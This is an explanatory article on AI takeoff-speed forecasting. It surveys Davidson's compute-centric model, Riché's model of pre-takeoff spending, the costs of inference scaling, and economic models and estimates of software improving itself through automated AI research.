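AI might be doing 40% of the tasks in AI research by the time it could do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy. Developers know their own work well, have plenty of computer code for AI to learn from, and rarely need regulators' approval to change how they work.

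Across Davidson's simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. With his best guess for every input, it cut takeoff from 12 years to 5.

### How long takeoff lasts

Davidson and colleagues at the research group Epoch then ran 10,000 simulations with different combinations of inputs. They threw out combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which it plainly couldn't in 2022. Most of the rejected combinations paired a low requirement for AGI with a wide gap, so the median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about 4 years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff to 2.9 years. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs lasted under 0.8 years, and another tenth lasted over 12.5 years.

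Davidson adjusted these results to get his own probabilities. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He also lengthened takeoffs in general by about 30%, since developers need time to gather data and put new systems to work. The table gives his probabilities from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, assuming AGI arrives by 2100.

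| Takeoff length | Median requirement for AGI of 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

He warned that the numbers were "not robust" and that further arguments could easily change them. The effect of a lower requirement also depends on which tasks he counts. In the simulations, lowering the median requirement to 10^31 shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years across the whole economy, but only from 4.3 to 3.7 years across the tasks in AI research. The head start in automating AI research may explain much of the difference.

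All these takeoffs end at AGI. Davidson expects AGI to multiply the work going into software research at least tenfold, so he expects superintelligence less than a year later unless people choose to go slower.

### Easier AGI and narrower gaps

A simplified version of the model shows why Davidson's two findings don't conflict. In it, AGI is 10 orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks. After that, it grows by 1 order of magnitude a year, because AI helps with the research.

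| World | Distance to 20% of tasks (orders of magnitude) | Gap from there to AGI | Takeoff starts | AGI arrives | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 4 | Year 15 | Year 19 | 4 years |
| Easier AGI | 6 | 2 | Year 15 | Year 17 | 2 years |
| Equally hard AGI, narrower gap | 8 | 2 | Year 20 | Year 22 | 2 years |
| Faster growth before takeoff | 6 | 4 | Year 7.5 | Year 11.5 | 4 years |

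If AGI is easier to develop, nothing changes before takeoff, but AI needs less further progress once takeoff begins. AGI therefore arrives earlier, and sooner after the weaker AI. The full model adds another reason for a short takeoff. If AGI requires little effective compute, AI reaches the 20% milestone while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can raise that share quickly during takeoff.

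A low requirement only sets an upper limit on the gap, so this finding also depends on Davidson's judgment. He would guess a gap of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude if AGI required 10^30 FLOP and 5 to 6 if it required 10^38 or more, and he built such a correlation into the simulations.

If AGI is equally hard but the gap is narrower, useful AI arrives five years later because people have to cover two more orders of magnitude without its help. That takes them five years instead of two, so AGI comes three years later even though takeoff is two years shorter. Davidson found the same proportions in the full model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where shortening takeoff by two years while keeping the requirement fixed delays AGI by about three.

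In the last row of the table, as in the earlier toy example, growth doubles only before takeoff, so AGI comes sooner but takeoff takes just as long. Neither finding applies to a deliberate speed-up like this, because both compare worlds with different technology.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson worried that a company might buy most of the output of Nvidia or the chipmaker TSMC for a year and make the largest training run 100 times bigger. If the gap was 2 orders of magnitude or less, this could take AI all the way across it. Developers could rule this out by making their training runs as large as possible before AI reached the 20% milestone, leaving no room for a sudden increase. But Davidson didn't recommend this, because larger runs might alert investors to AI's potential and bring AGI forward by many years, leaving less time for safety work. Riché later ran the model with extra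 spending before takeoff to estimate the size of these effects.

Investment growth may affect takeoff speed less than the technology does. When Davidson varied each input separately, the requirement for AGI had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap, then the penalty for having many researchers work at once and the returns to software research. Investment growth wasn't among the seven inputs he listed as most important. The ranking depends on the range he considered plausible for each input, so investment growth far above his range could still have a large effect.

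### Whether a gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner

Before Davidson's model, the LessWrong post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argued without numbers that a gradual takeoff brings AGI forward. In a gradual takeoff, early AI helps with research, attracts money, and frees people from other jobs to work on AI. The post compared total progress to the area under a curve of research speed over time. Reaching AGI requires the same area whether takeoff is gradual or sudden, so it takes longer if research speed stays low.

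The original title left out the condition about difficulty, and a commenter objected. One person can expect a sudden takeoff next week and another a gradual one between 2150 and 2200 without either being inconsistent, because they disagree about how hard AGI is. The title now includes the condition.

Another commenter thought that holding the difficulty fixed still wasn't enough. For example, suppose a sudden takeoff would produce AGI in year 20. If a gradual takeoff would also produce AGI in year 20 without help from AI, that help brings the date forward, perhaps to year 10. But one could instead assume that AI half as difficult as AGI arrives in year 20 in both worlds. AGI then follows at once in the sudden world. In the gradual world, it would follow in year 30 without help from weaker AI and in year 25 with it, which is still later than in the sudden world.

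The two calculations give different results because they hold different milestones fixed. The commenter's second calculation resembles a comparison between the starting case and the easier AGI in the table above. In each comparison, the two scenarios begin takeoff in the same year, and the one with the longer takeoff reaches AGI later. If the gradual world needs the extra ten years because AI has to make more progress beyond the halfway point, Davidson would count its AGI as harder. If it needs them because research slows down, the difficulty is the same in both worlds and the post's conclusion does not hold.

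A third commenter pointed out that early AI can't attract useful investment if the field already has all the resources it can absorb. Davidson's model includes a milder form of this limit, a penalty for having many researchers work at once. The more crowded research already is, the less a gradual takeoff brings AGI forward.

One participant proposed dropping the word "gradual" and claiming only that faster growth before takeoff brings AGI sooner, however difficult AGI is to develop. That is clearly true, but it does not determine how long takeoff lasts, as the last row of the table shows.

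### The requirements for easy tasks

The date of wake-up depends on how much effective compute AI needs for the easiest 6% of tasks. Davidson didn't estimate this separately. A critic who read the model's code found that it calculates the figure from the requirement for AGI and the gap. If R is the requirement for AGI and u is the seventh root of the gap, the code uses these values:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute required |
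|---|---|
| 100% | R |
| 20% | R / u^7 |
| 10% | R / u^8.5 |
| 5% | R / u^9.5 |

Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more effective compute than Davidson thought, while 20% of tasks still need 10^32 FLOP. A user of the model would raise R from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap from 10^4 to 10^7. This increases u from about 3.7 to 10, which lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks from roughly 4 × 10^30 FLOP to 3 × 10^29, even though the new evidence was only about the hardest tasks. When the critic ran the model with these settings, AI reached 6% of tasks about 2.5 years sooner, and the jump in investment also came sooner.

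Davidson linked the two ends of the range because, if AI masters the harder tasks at widely different levels of effective compute, the same may be true of the easier ones. This is plausible as a general tendency, but not for every piece of evidence. For example, researchers might learn that the hardest tasks need an expensive kind of training that is irrelevant to the easy ones.

The critic wrote an alternative version in which the requirements below 20% depend only on the requirement at 20%. In this version, making AGI harder did not change the date of wake-up, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6. The critic also tried a near-zero gap, as if one clever trick could turn AI that does 20% of tasks into AGI. Takeoff lasted less than a year in both versions, but AGI came 3.4 years earlier than with Davidson's best guesses in the alternative version and just over one year earlier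 in the original. How much the code affects takeoff length therefore depends on the scenario, and a user who changes the gap may also unintentionally change the date of the investment boom.

### What slows takeoff may also delay AGI

The same critic questioned the trade-off between a shorter takeoff and a later AGI. Davidson found this trade-off by changing the gap while holding the other inputs fixed, but the cause of a slow takeoff could also affect those inputs. The trade-off holds only if the causes of slow takeoff and the causes of late AGI are independent for a given difficulty of AGI, and Davidson didn't argue that they are.

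The critic gave the example of a world where organizations find it hard to fit AI into their work. The gap would be wider, since AI would have to be much better before anyone could hand over the remaining tasks, but partial automation would also help research less. To represent this world, the critic set the gap to 10^7 and ρ to −1.25, which lowers the maximum boost from automating half of research from 8 times to about 3.5 times. The critic also removed the model's option for developers to make up for a smaller training run by giving AI more time to think. Takeoff became slower and AGI came later, even though the requirement for AGI stayed at 10^36 FLOP.

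A deliberate slowdown would also make takeoff longer and AGI later, without changing how hard AGI is to build. Davidson thought people might choose to go slower if they became more worried about AI after it reached the 20% milestone. His trade-off holds for worlds that differ only in the gap, but it doesn't cover every reason why takeoff might be slow.

The critic made a similar objection to Davidson's claim that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to build. Davidson had found it difficult to get such a long takeoff from the model if AGI required less than about 10^38 FLOP. The critic argued that AI could automate the easy tasks soon and then stall for lack of good data on the others, and that investors might lose interest. Takeoff could then be long even if AGI needed relatively little computation. The model can't produce this outcome because it has no separate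 input for data, an omission that Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its summary.

### The model with newer data

According to the AI Futures Project, the model's original estimate for AGI was around 2040 with Davidson's own settings. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. In December 2025, the project reported that with newer data, the model's median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch, gives 2034.

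The project reported new dates for AGI but no new takeoff lengths, and the faster progress could make takeoff either shorter or longer. Davidson estimated that if r for software were 2.5 instead of 1.25, AGI would arrive about three years sooner and takeoff would be faster. Larger training runs could slow takeoff if developers used a bigger share of the world's chips for them, because his shortest takeoffs depend on developers still being able to raise that share.

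## Riché's model of spending more before takeoff

Davidson's two findings compare worlds with different technology. Maxime Riché asked what happens if the technology is the same but developers spend more on it before takeoff. His post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) is about whether speeding up AI lowers the maximum takeoff speed. He expressly left aside whether speeding it up is good or bad. He had thought investing early might soften takeoff, but in his model it had the opposite effect if AGI comes soon.

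Riché's takeoff starts when AI can automate roughly 90% of cognitive work, which is later than Davidson's starting point. He calculates how fast capability grows at that moment but doesn't estimate how long takeoff lasts.

### Three reserves and a fixed starting point

The model adds up three inputs:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

These are the three factors in Davidson's effective compute, where hardware efficiency means computation per dollar. With base-10 logarithms, the sum is effective compute in orders of magnitude. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches 36, which matches Davidson's best guess of 10^36 FLOP for AGI.

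Each input has an overhang, which Riché treats as a reserve of fixed size. The investment reserve, for example, is 4 orders of magnitude. Before takeoff, developers use up a small share of what remains in each reserve every year. During takeoff, he makes the rate 100 times higher, adjusted for the delays in improving each input, because money and skilled labour no longer hold developers back. The speed of takeoff is then:

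takeoff speed = sum over the three reserves of (orders of magnitude left × share used up per year)

Takeoff always starts at the same total, so if developers draw more from one reserve beforehand, they leave more in another. Suppose AI is 12 orders of magnitude short of takeoff, and developers would normally get 2 of them from investment, 5 from hardware and 5 from software. If they raise spending early and get 3 from investment, they need only 9 from hardware and software instead of 10. Takeoff then starts sooner, but with one more order of magnitude left in those two reserves.

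The software reserve matters most because Riché assumes it is the largest and the quickest to use up. He puts the time to build a new supercomputer at 15 months, whereas a better algorithm can run on existing chips. Like early spending, a pause that mainly stopped software research would lead AI to reach the threshold with less efficient software and more room to improve it. This is the "backfire" in his title.

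### More copies on a bigger computer

Riché's second mechanism depends on how many copies of a new model can run at once on the computer that trained it. This number is the training-to-running ratio, which he calls the "training/inference asymmetry" (inference means running a trained model). *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, quotes an estimate that OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once, each producing ten words a second.

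The ratio rises with the size of the training run. With 100 times the computation, developers train a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much data. To finish in the same number of months, they need a computer 100 times larger. Each copy of the new model takes 10 times as much computing power to run, so 10 times as many copies fit on the computer. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* describes the same relationship, in which the computation needed to train a model rises roughly with the square of the computation needed to run it.

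In Riché's model, these copies do software research. They are clones and will duplicate some of each other's work, so he assumes that their output grows with the square root of their number. He considers this a mild penalty because plenty of promising ideas should remain at the start of takeoff. The pace of software research therefore grows with the square root of the square root of investment:

| Investment in the training run | Size of the model | Copies that fit on the training computer | Pace of software research |
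|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | About 3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Riché then compared his baseline with a scenario in which developers use up the investment reserve three times faster before takeoff. Without the extra copies, the maximum speed rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year, an increase of about 10%. With them, it rose from 24 to 52. Most of the danger he found in early spending therefore comes from the bigger computer rather than the unused software gains.

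A rough calculation with his settings shows where the doubling comes from. In the baseline, developers use up about 3.7% of the remaining investment reserve a year, or 1.9 of the 4 orders of magnitude over 17 years. At three times that rate, they use up 3.4, which makes the training run about 30 times more expensive. The fourth root of 30 is about 2.3, close to the doubling. The factor in the model is a little lower because the hurried takeoff starts before the 17 years are up.

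### When spending would have reached its limit anyway

In Riché's long-timelines scenario, early investment doesn't change the maximum speed of takeoff. If AGI is far off, companies have strong commercial reasons to reach the largest affordable training run before takeoff, whatever they spend now. Extra spending today only gets them to that limit sooner. If all the extra money goes into training runs, takeoff starts on the same date, with the same reserves and number of copies. If some of it pays for research, takeoff may start sooner, but Riché expects no change in speed as long as hardware and software benefit equally. People also get more time to study the more capable models.

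The size of the effect therefore depends on how much developers could otherwise still scale up training runs when takeoff starts. If developers made the 10- to 100-fold increase that Davidson expected to still be possible in 2030 before takeoff began, Riché's formula implies that software research would be about 1.8 to 3.2 times faster at the start of takeoff.

Riché still thought that a world with short timelines could have a gentler takeoff than one with long timelines, because if AI reaches the threshold with a small training run, fewer copies of it can run on the computer. But developers who bring AGI forward by paying for a larger run lose that advantage.

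He also checked his result against Davidson's model. When he raised the growth rate of the share of world output that goes to computing power, the maximum takeoff speed rose, both with Davidson's best guesses and with a lower requirement for AGI. He thought it plausible that the two models agreed but said the check was clearly not enough to show that his was correct.

The check is also weak because Riché raised the growth rate of spending both before and after wake-up, when investment jumps in Davidson's model. Faster growth in spending during takeoff speeds up takeoff directly, even if neither of his two mechanisms is at work. To test early spending alone, he would have had to raise only the growth rate before wake-up.

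### What the model leaves out

One commenter objected that the investment reserve isn't fixed. It depends on how much of the world's stock of AI chips the largest training run uses, and spending on those chips, the commenter said, was doubling every couple of years. Suppose developers could make their largest run 100 times larger today, and this reserve doubles every two years if they don't use it. Six years later, they could make the run 800 times larger. Spending that brings takeoff forward by six years gives the reserve less time to grow, a benefit that Riché's model leaves out. He replied that he would see whether he could correct this. The benefit is smaller if early spending also encourages chipmakers to expand, as it has since 2022.

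The objection also affects the number of copies. Riché counts only the copies that fit on the training computer, but a company can run its AI on all its chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that final training runs account for less than half of what companies spend on computing for research and development.

Suppose a company owns a million chips and trains a model on 10,000 of them, and each copy of the model needs one chip to run. The company can run 10,000 copies on the training chips, or a million on all its chips. If it instead trains on all million chips, the model is 10 times larger, so each copy needs 10 chips and the company can run 100,000 copies. Riché counts only the copies that fit on the training chips, so by his count the number rises tenfold, but the number the company can run on all its chips falls by a factor of ten. His second mechanism therefore works if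 early investment pays for new chips. If developers only move existing chips into the training run, it can have the opposite effect.

His formula includes only the amount of money spent, but the size of the computer also depends on how much computation each dollar buys. When takeoff starts earlier, chips have had less time to improve, so the same money buys a smaller computer. This is another reason the formula probably overstates the effect of early spending.

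Riché called the model illustrative and said some of its nine parameters were arbitrary. He chose the rate of progress before takeoff so that takeoff would start around 2040, as in Davidson's best guess at the time. The hundredfold acceleration has no independent support. At 24 orders of magnitude a year, AI would gain as much in two months as it does across Davidson's whole gap. Riché considered the relative changes more important than the absolute speeds, but those changes also depend on the sizes he gave the reserves.

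Doubling the maximum speed does not necessarily halve the length of takeoff. In the model, developers use up a constant share of whatever remains in a reserve, so the reserve never reaches zero and takeoff has no definite end. If takeoff ends when 90% of the software reserve is gone, a larger reserve raises the speed without changing the length, while more AI researchers shorten takeoff. If takeoff instead ends at a fixed level of capability, a larger software reserve shortens it too.

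Davidson's takeoff is also nearly over by the time Riché's begins. Riché's results are little help in estimating how long AI takes to go from 20% to 90% of tasks. That time depends partly on how much of the available money developers have already spent.

Another commenter pointed out that developers who coordinated could go orders of magnitude slower than the technical maximum.

### Capability from longer reasoning

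Riché thought that some kinds of software progress could lower the maximum speed. Work on scaffolding, software that has a model tackle a task in many steps, makes AI more capable but also more expensive to run. He suggested it might be safer to have 10 expensive AI researchers in 2029 than to start with 10,000 cheap ones in 2030.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this trade-off more realistic. It writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and its score on a mathematics competition rose steadily as the computation it used to reason multiplied. *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* (2024) concluded that the first AGI would cost billions of dollars to train and millions to run. Developers would reach AGI sooner than without long reasoning, but they could run far fewer copies at first, so AGI would take longer to spread.

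The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if a company makes its AI more capable by using 100 times more computation on each task, it can run the new model on only 1% as many tasks at once. By Riché's square-root rule, a hundredth of the copies would do software research at a tenth of the pace, which would cancel the effect of a 10,000-fold increase in investment.

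Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made an estimate in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He supposed that the first AI able to match top human experts would cost ten times as much as a human expert at $300 an hour. He expected a leading company to have about $15 million worth of computing an hour three years later, and he counted four hours of AI work for every hour a person works:

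$15 million / ($300 × 10) × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents

Earlier estimates had put the number in the tens or hundreds of millions. But Greenblatt also expected AI to become cheaper so quickly that the number might pass a million within a year. When a reader asked how long the scarcity would last, he said three months or less seemed plausible.

The speed of each copy also matters. One commenter on the 2024 post estimated that a language model produces text about 300 times faster than a person can reason, assuming the person manages one token (a word or part of a word) a second for eight hours a day. Even a few AI researchers could finish some work much sooner than people would.

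A more serious objection is that companies can use expensive reasoning to train cheap models. Ryan Kidd argued in *Scaling inference* that leading models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected, citing OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 for a single task. The writer Gwern replied that much of the purpose of a model like o1 is to produce training data. Whenever it finds a correct answer, developers can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on the rest. That model needs less reasoning to solve the same problem. Ord also distinguished reasoning used in training from reasoning used for customers, and argued that only the latter clearly reduces the number of copies.

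### What reasoning has cost since

Data from 2025 supports the claim that new abilities are expensive at first. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used METR's measurements to compare AI models with software engineers who cost $120 an hour. He calculated each model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as a person. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as models took on longer tasks, though he had few models to compare and suspected that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were too high.

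An increase in the total cost of a task wouldn't be enough to support the argument, because AI also uses more computation now that it does larger tasks, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. If a task twice as long costs twice as much, a company can still do as many hours of work with the same chips. Ord's hourly costs are better evidence because they account for task length.

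But the high prices don't last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by only about two-thirds in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of its research, gives a faster estimate from September 2026, that the cost of a given level of performance across five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

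At these rates, the extra cost of reasoning would disappear within a few years. The table shows how long that would take if the first AGI costs 100 or 1,000 times more to run than it would without long reasoning. The last row uses the rate Greenblatt considered for a period when AI speeds up research.

| Fall in cost per year | Time to offset a 100-fold extra cost | Time to offset a 1,000-fold extra cost |
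|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 3 years |
| 13 times | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

A delay of two or three years would matter a lot in a takeoff as short as Davidson's median of about three years. But AI could shorten the delay, since people still did most of the research when the costs in the first three rows fell. On the other hand, the data may exaggerate how quickly abilities become cheap. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on the output of larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem less reliable elsewhere. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't do varied work well.

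The supply of chips has grown too. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running leading models at once. If each copy of the first AGI needed 1,000 times more computing power than one of these agents, the same hardware would run only 33,000 to 171,000 copies, and no single company owns all of it. Under that assumption, automated researchers would be scarce at first, even with far more hardware than existed when Riché wrote.

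Long reasoning therefore probably makes takeoff start earlier and more slowly, which lengthens takeoff unless it also brings the end forward by as much. Its effect on maximum speed is less clear. Greenblatt expects that once costs fall, a company could run AI well above human level for what it previously paid to run AI that matched top experts. The fastest progress might then come later in takeoff without being any slower.

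## Software improving itself on a fixed stock of chips

Riché chose the rate at which developers in his model use up a reserve of software gains, but economists try to calculate that rate. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Economists usually study this software feedback loop by assuming that the number of chips stays the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that this assumption is reasonable over short periods because a company can use better software almost at once, while more or better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

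Takeoff here starts when AI does the research and ends when software is far better than it was at the start. Developers can reach the starting point by buying more chips or by improving their algorithms, and the length of takeoff depends on which they did.

### The feedback equation

Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how new ideas produce growth:

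dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the research input, which has so far been mostly human researchers. λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times faster. β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

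growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If the number of human researchers stays the same, growth slows as software improves, because A^β rises and E doesn't. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

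Economists often state this condition using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It plays the same role as the r in Davidson's model, which he set at 1.25 for software. When r is above 1, doubling the total research done to date more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner.

### Arriving with more chips or better algorithms

To see what chips do, let C be the chips that run AI researchers, so that E = C × A. The equation becomes:

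dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+k), where k = λ − β

If k is positive, A reaches infinity after a finite time. Starting from software of quality A₀, that time is:

time to the endpoint = A₀^(−k) / (k × C^λ)

Now suppose that takeoff starts when effective compute, C × A₀, reaches a fixed level. Developers with more chips then start takeoff with poorer software. Replacing A₀ with that level divided by C makes takeoff time proportional to C^(−β), so takeoff is shorter when developers rely more on chips, and less on software, to reach that level.

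The table shows the equation's results for λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, assuming the first doubling of software quality takes 3 months in the starting case. These inputs are invented for illustration, and the results are not published estimates.

| Chips at the start | Software quality at the start | First doubling | Ten doublings | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 14 months | 16 months |
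| 2 | 1/2 | 2.4 months | 11 months | 13 months |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3.7 months | 17 months | 20 months |

All three rows start with the same research input, because the extra chips exactly offset the less efficient AI running on them. The rows differ in how many discoveries remain. In the second row, software is one doubling behind, so the researchers still have easier improvements to find, and growth is about 1.23 times faster at every level of effective compute.

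Riché reached a similar result with his reserves. The equation also makes Altman's 2023 footnote more precise. Takeoff lasts longer if better algorithms bring AGI forward, because it starts with fewer chips, as in the third row, but it is shorter if a rush to buy chips brings AGI forward. The third row assumes that whatever sped up the algorithms stops doing so once takeoff begins. A lasting improvement in research methods would also speed up growth during takeoff, which could cancel the effect of starting with fewer chips.

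### Why nothing reaches infinity

The equation ends at infinity, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to get there. Something outside the model, such as a limit on how efficient software can be, would stop the acceleration first. The equation may still describe most of the growth before that point. In the table's first row, software becomes about 1,000 times better in the first 14 months, and all further improvement comes in the last two.

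Ord also points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but each improved AI takes time to build, a delay he calls the generation time. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the researchers now work twice as fast, and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, there are infinitely many doublings within four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed doubles every three months from the fourth doubling on, and ten doublings take a little over five years.

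Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Even without that, growth can be faster than exponential if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor, so takeoff could still be very short. According to Chan and colleagues, leading training runs can take three months or more. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, and this takes less time.

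### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r from historical data, as Davidson did, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates. Two are from Forethought, one by Eth and Davidson and the other by Davidson and Houlden. Two more are from Ho and Whitfill at Epoch AI. Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess.

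| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

Three of the four central values are above 1, but the ranges for computer chess and computer vision extend below 1. Eth and Davidson's range starts at 1, and only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The language model estimate is also the most relevant, since today's leading systems are language models.

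The data behind these numbers are rough. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work also helped. Chan and colleagues raise a more serious problem. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on larger computers. If so, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

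To estimate how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Better software now halves the computation needed to train a given model about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, each halving would take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

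This calculation may understate the initial speed, because it starts from the pace of human researchers. Chan and colleagues also estimate that once AI is good enough, a leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that companies employ now. That increase could speed up research immediately, even before the AI has improved its own software.

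The result is very sensitive to r. With Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 and the same β, a tenfold acceleration would take about 31 months instead of 17. It would also require software to improve nearly 100,000-fold instead of about 370-fold, and nobody knows whether software can improve that much. If improvement stopped at 1,000-fold, progress with an r of 1.2 would peak at only about four times its starting speed.

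The effect of chips depends on β as well as on the ratio. With a β of 1.01, starting takeoff with twice the chips and half the software quality would halve the length of takeoff, rather than shorten it by a fifth as in the table above. But the separate values of λ and β are less reliable than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, while the standard model assumes that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way.

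### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the equation, only AI researchers' total output matters, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with very little computing, but the project can't move faster than people finish the rest. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same chips over more tasks, and each chip does no more work than before. Progress can accelerate on its own only if both improve fast enough.

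Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and each return has to be above 1. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate of 92% a year by the 86% a year growth rate of research staff (both continuous rates), which gives a return of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. He used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributed 46% of the growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to more computing power. His estimate of the return on capability was 3.45.

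Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that the data are too weak and too old to treat this as a 49% probability that AI will accelerate on its own. He has more trust in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases.

The evidence on efficiency also conflicts the most. The falling price of running open models suggests that algorithms have made AI 117% more efficient each year, which would put the return at about 1.4. Another study retrained old designs with and without each major innovation. It found that the innovations made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Progress that doesn't depend on scale was only 9% a year, which would put the return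 at about 0.1, far too low for software progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because there are already enough chips for developers to find and use new ideas that pay off only at large scale.

When efficiency is the limit in Tadepalli's model, research eventually grows in proportion to the number of chips, so starting with more chips shortens takeoff, as in the simple equation. When capability is the limit, the long-run pace depends on how many people are available for the tasks AI can't do, and extra chips make little difference.

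His model assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it can't show what happens after full automation. It also barely accounts for AI with better research judgement than any person, which drives the AI Futures Project's forecasts. It includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips needed for experiments.

### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used most of the rest. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 useful experiments a month. If it replaces 2,000 human researchers with the equivalent of 2 million, the new researchers may choose better experiments and learn more from each,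 but they still can't run more than 1,000 a month.

More efficient algorithms solve this if small experiments are informative, because each experiment then takes less compute. But if an experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of a full training run, the company can still run only 1,000 a month. It uses the better algorithms to train a more powerful model on the same chips, and the experiments have to scale up with the model.

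In the extreme case where only the number of experiments matters, research input stays constant and the feedback loop disappears. With the earlier values of λ and β and a first doubling of 3 months, ten doublings of software quality would take 91 months instead of 14. Starting with twice the chips and half the software quality would reduce this to 74 months, the same 19% reduction as before, because easier discoveries would remain. The experiment bottleneck could therefore make takeoff several times longer, but starting with more chips and lower software quality would still shorten it.

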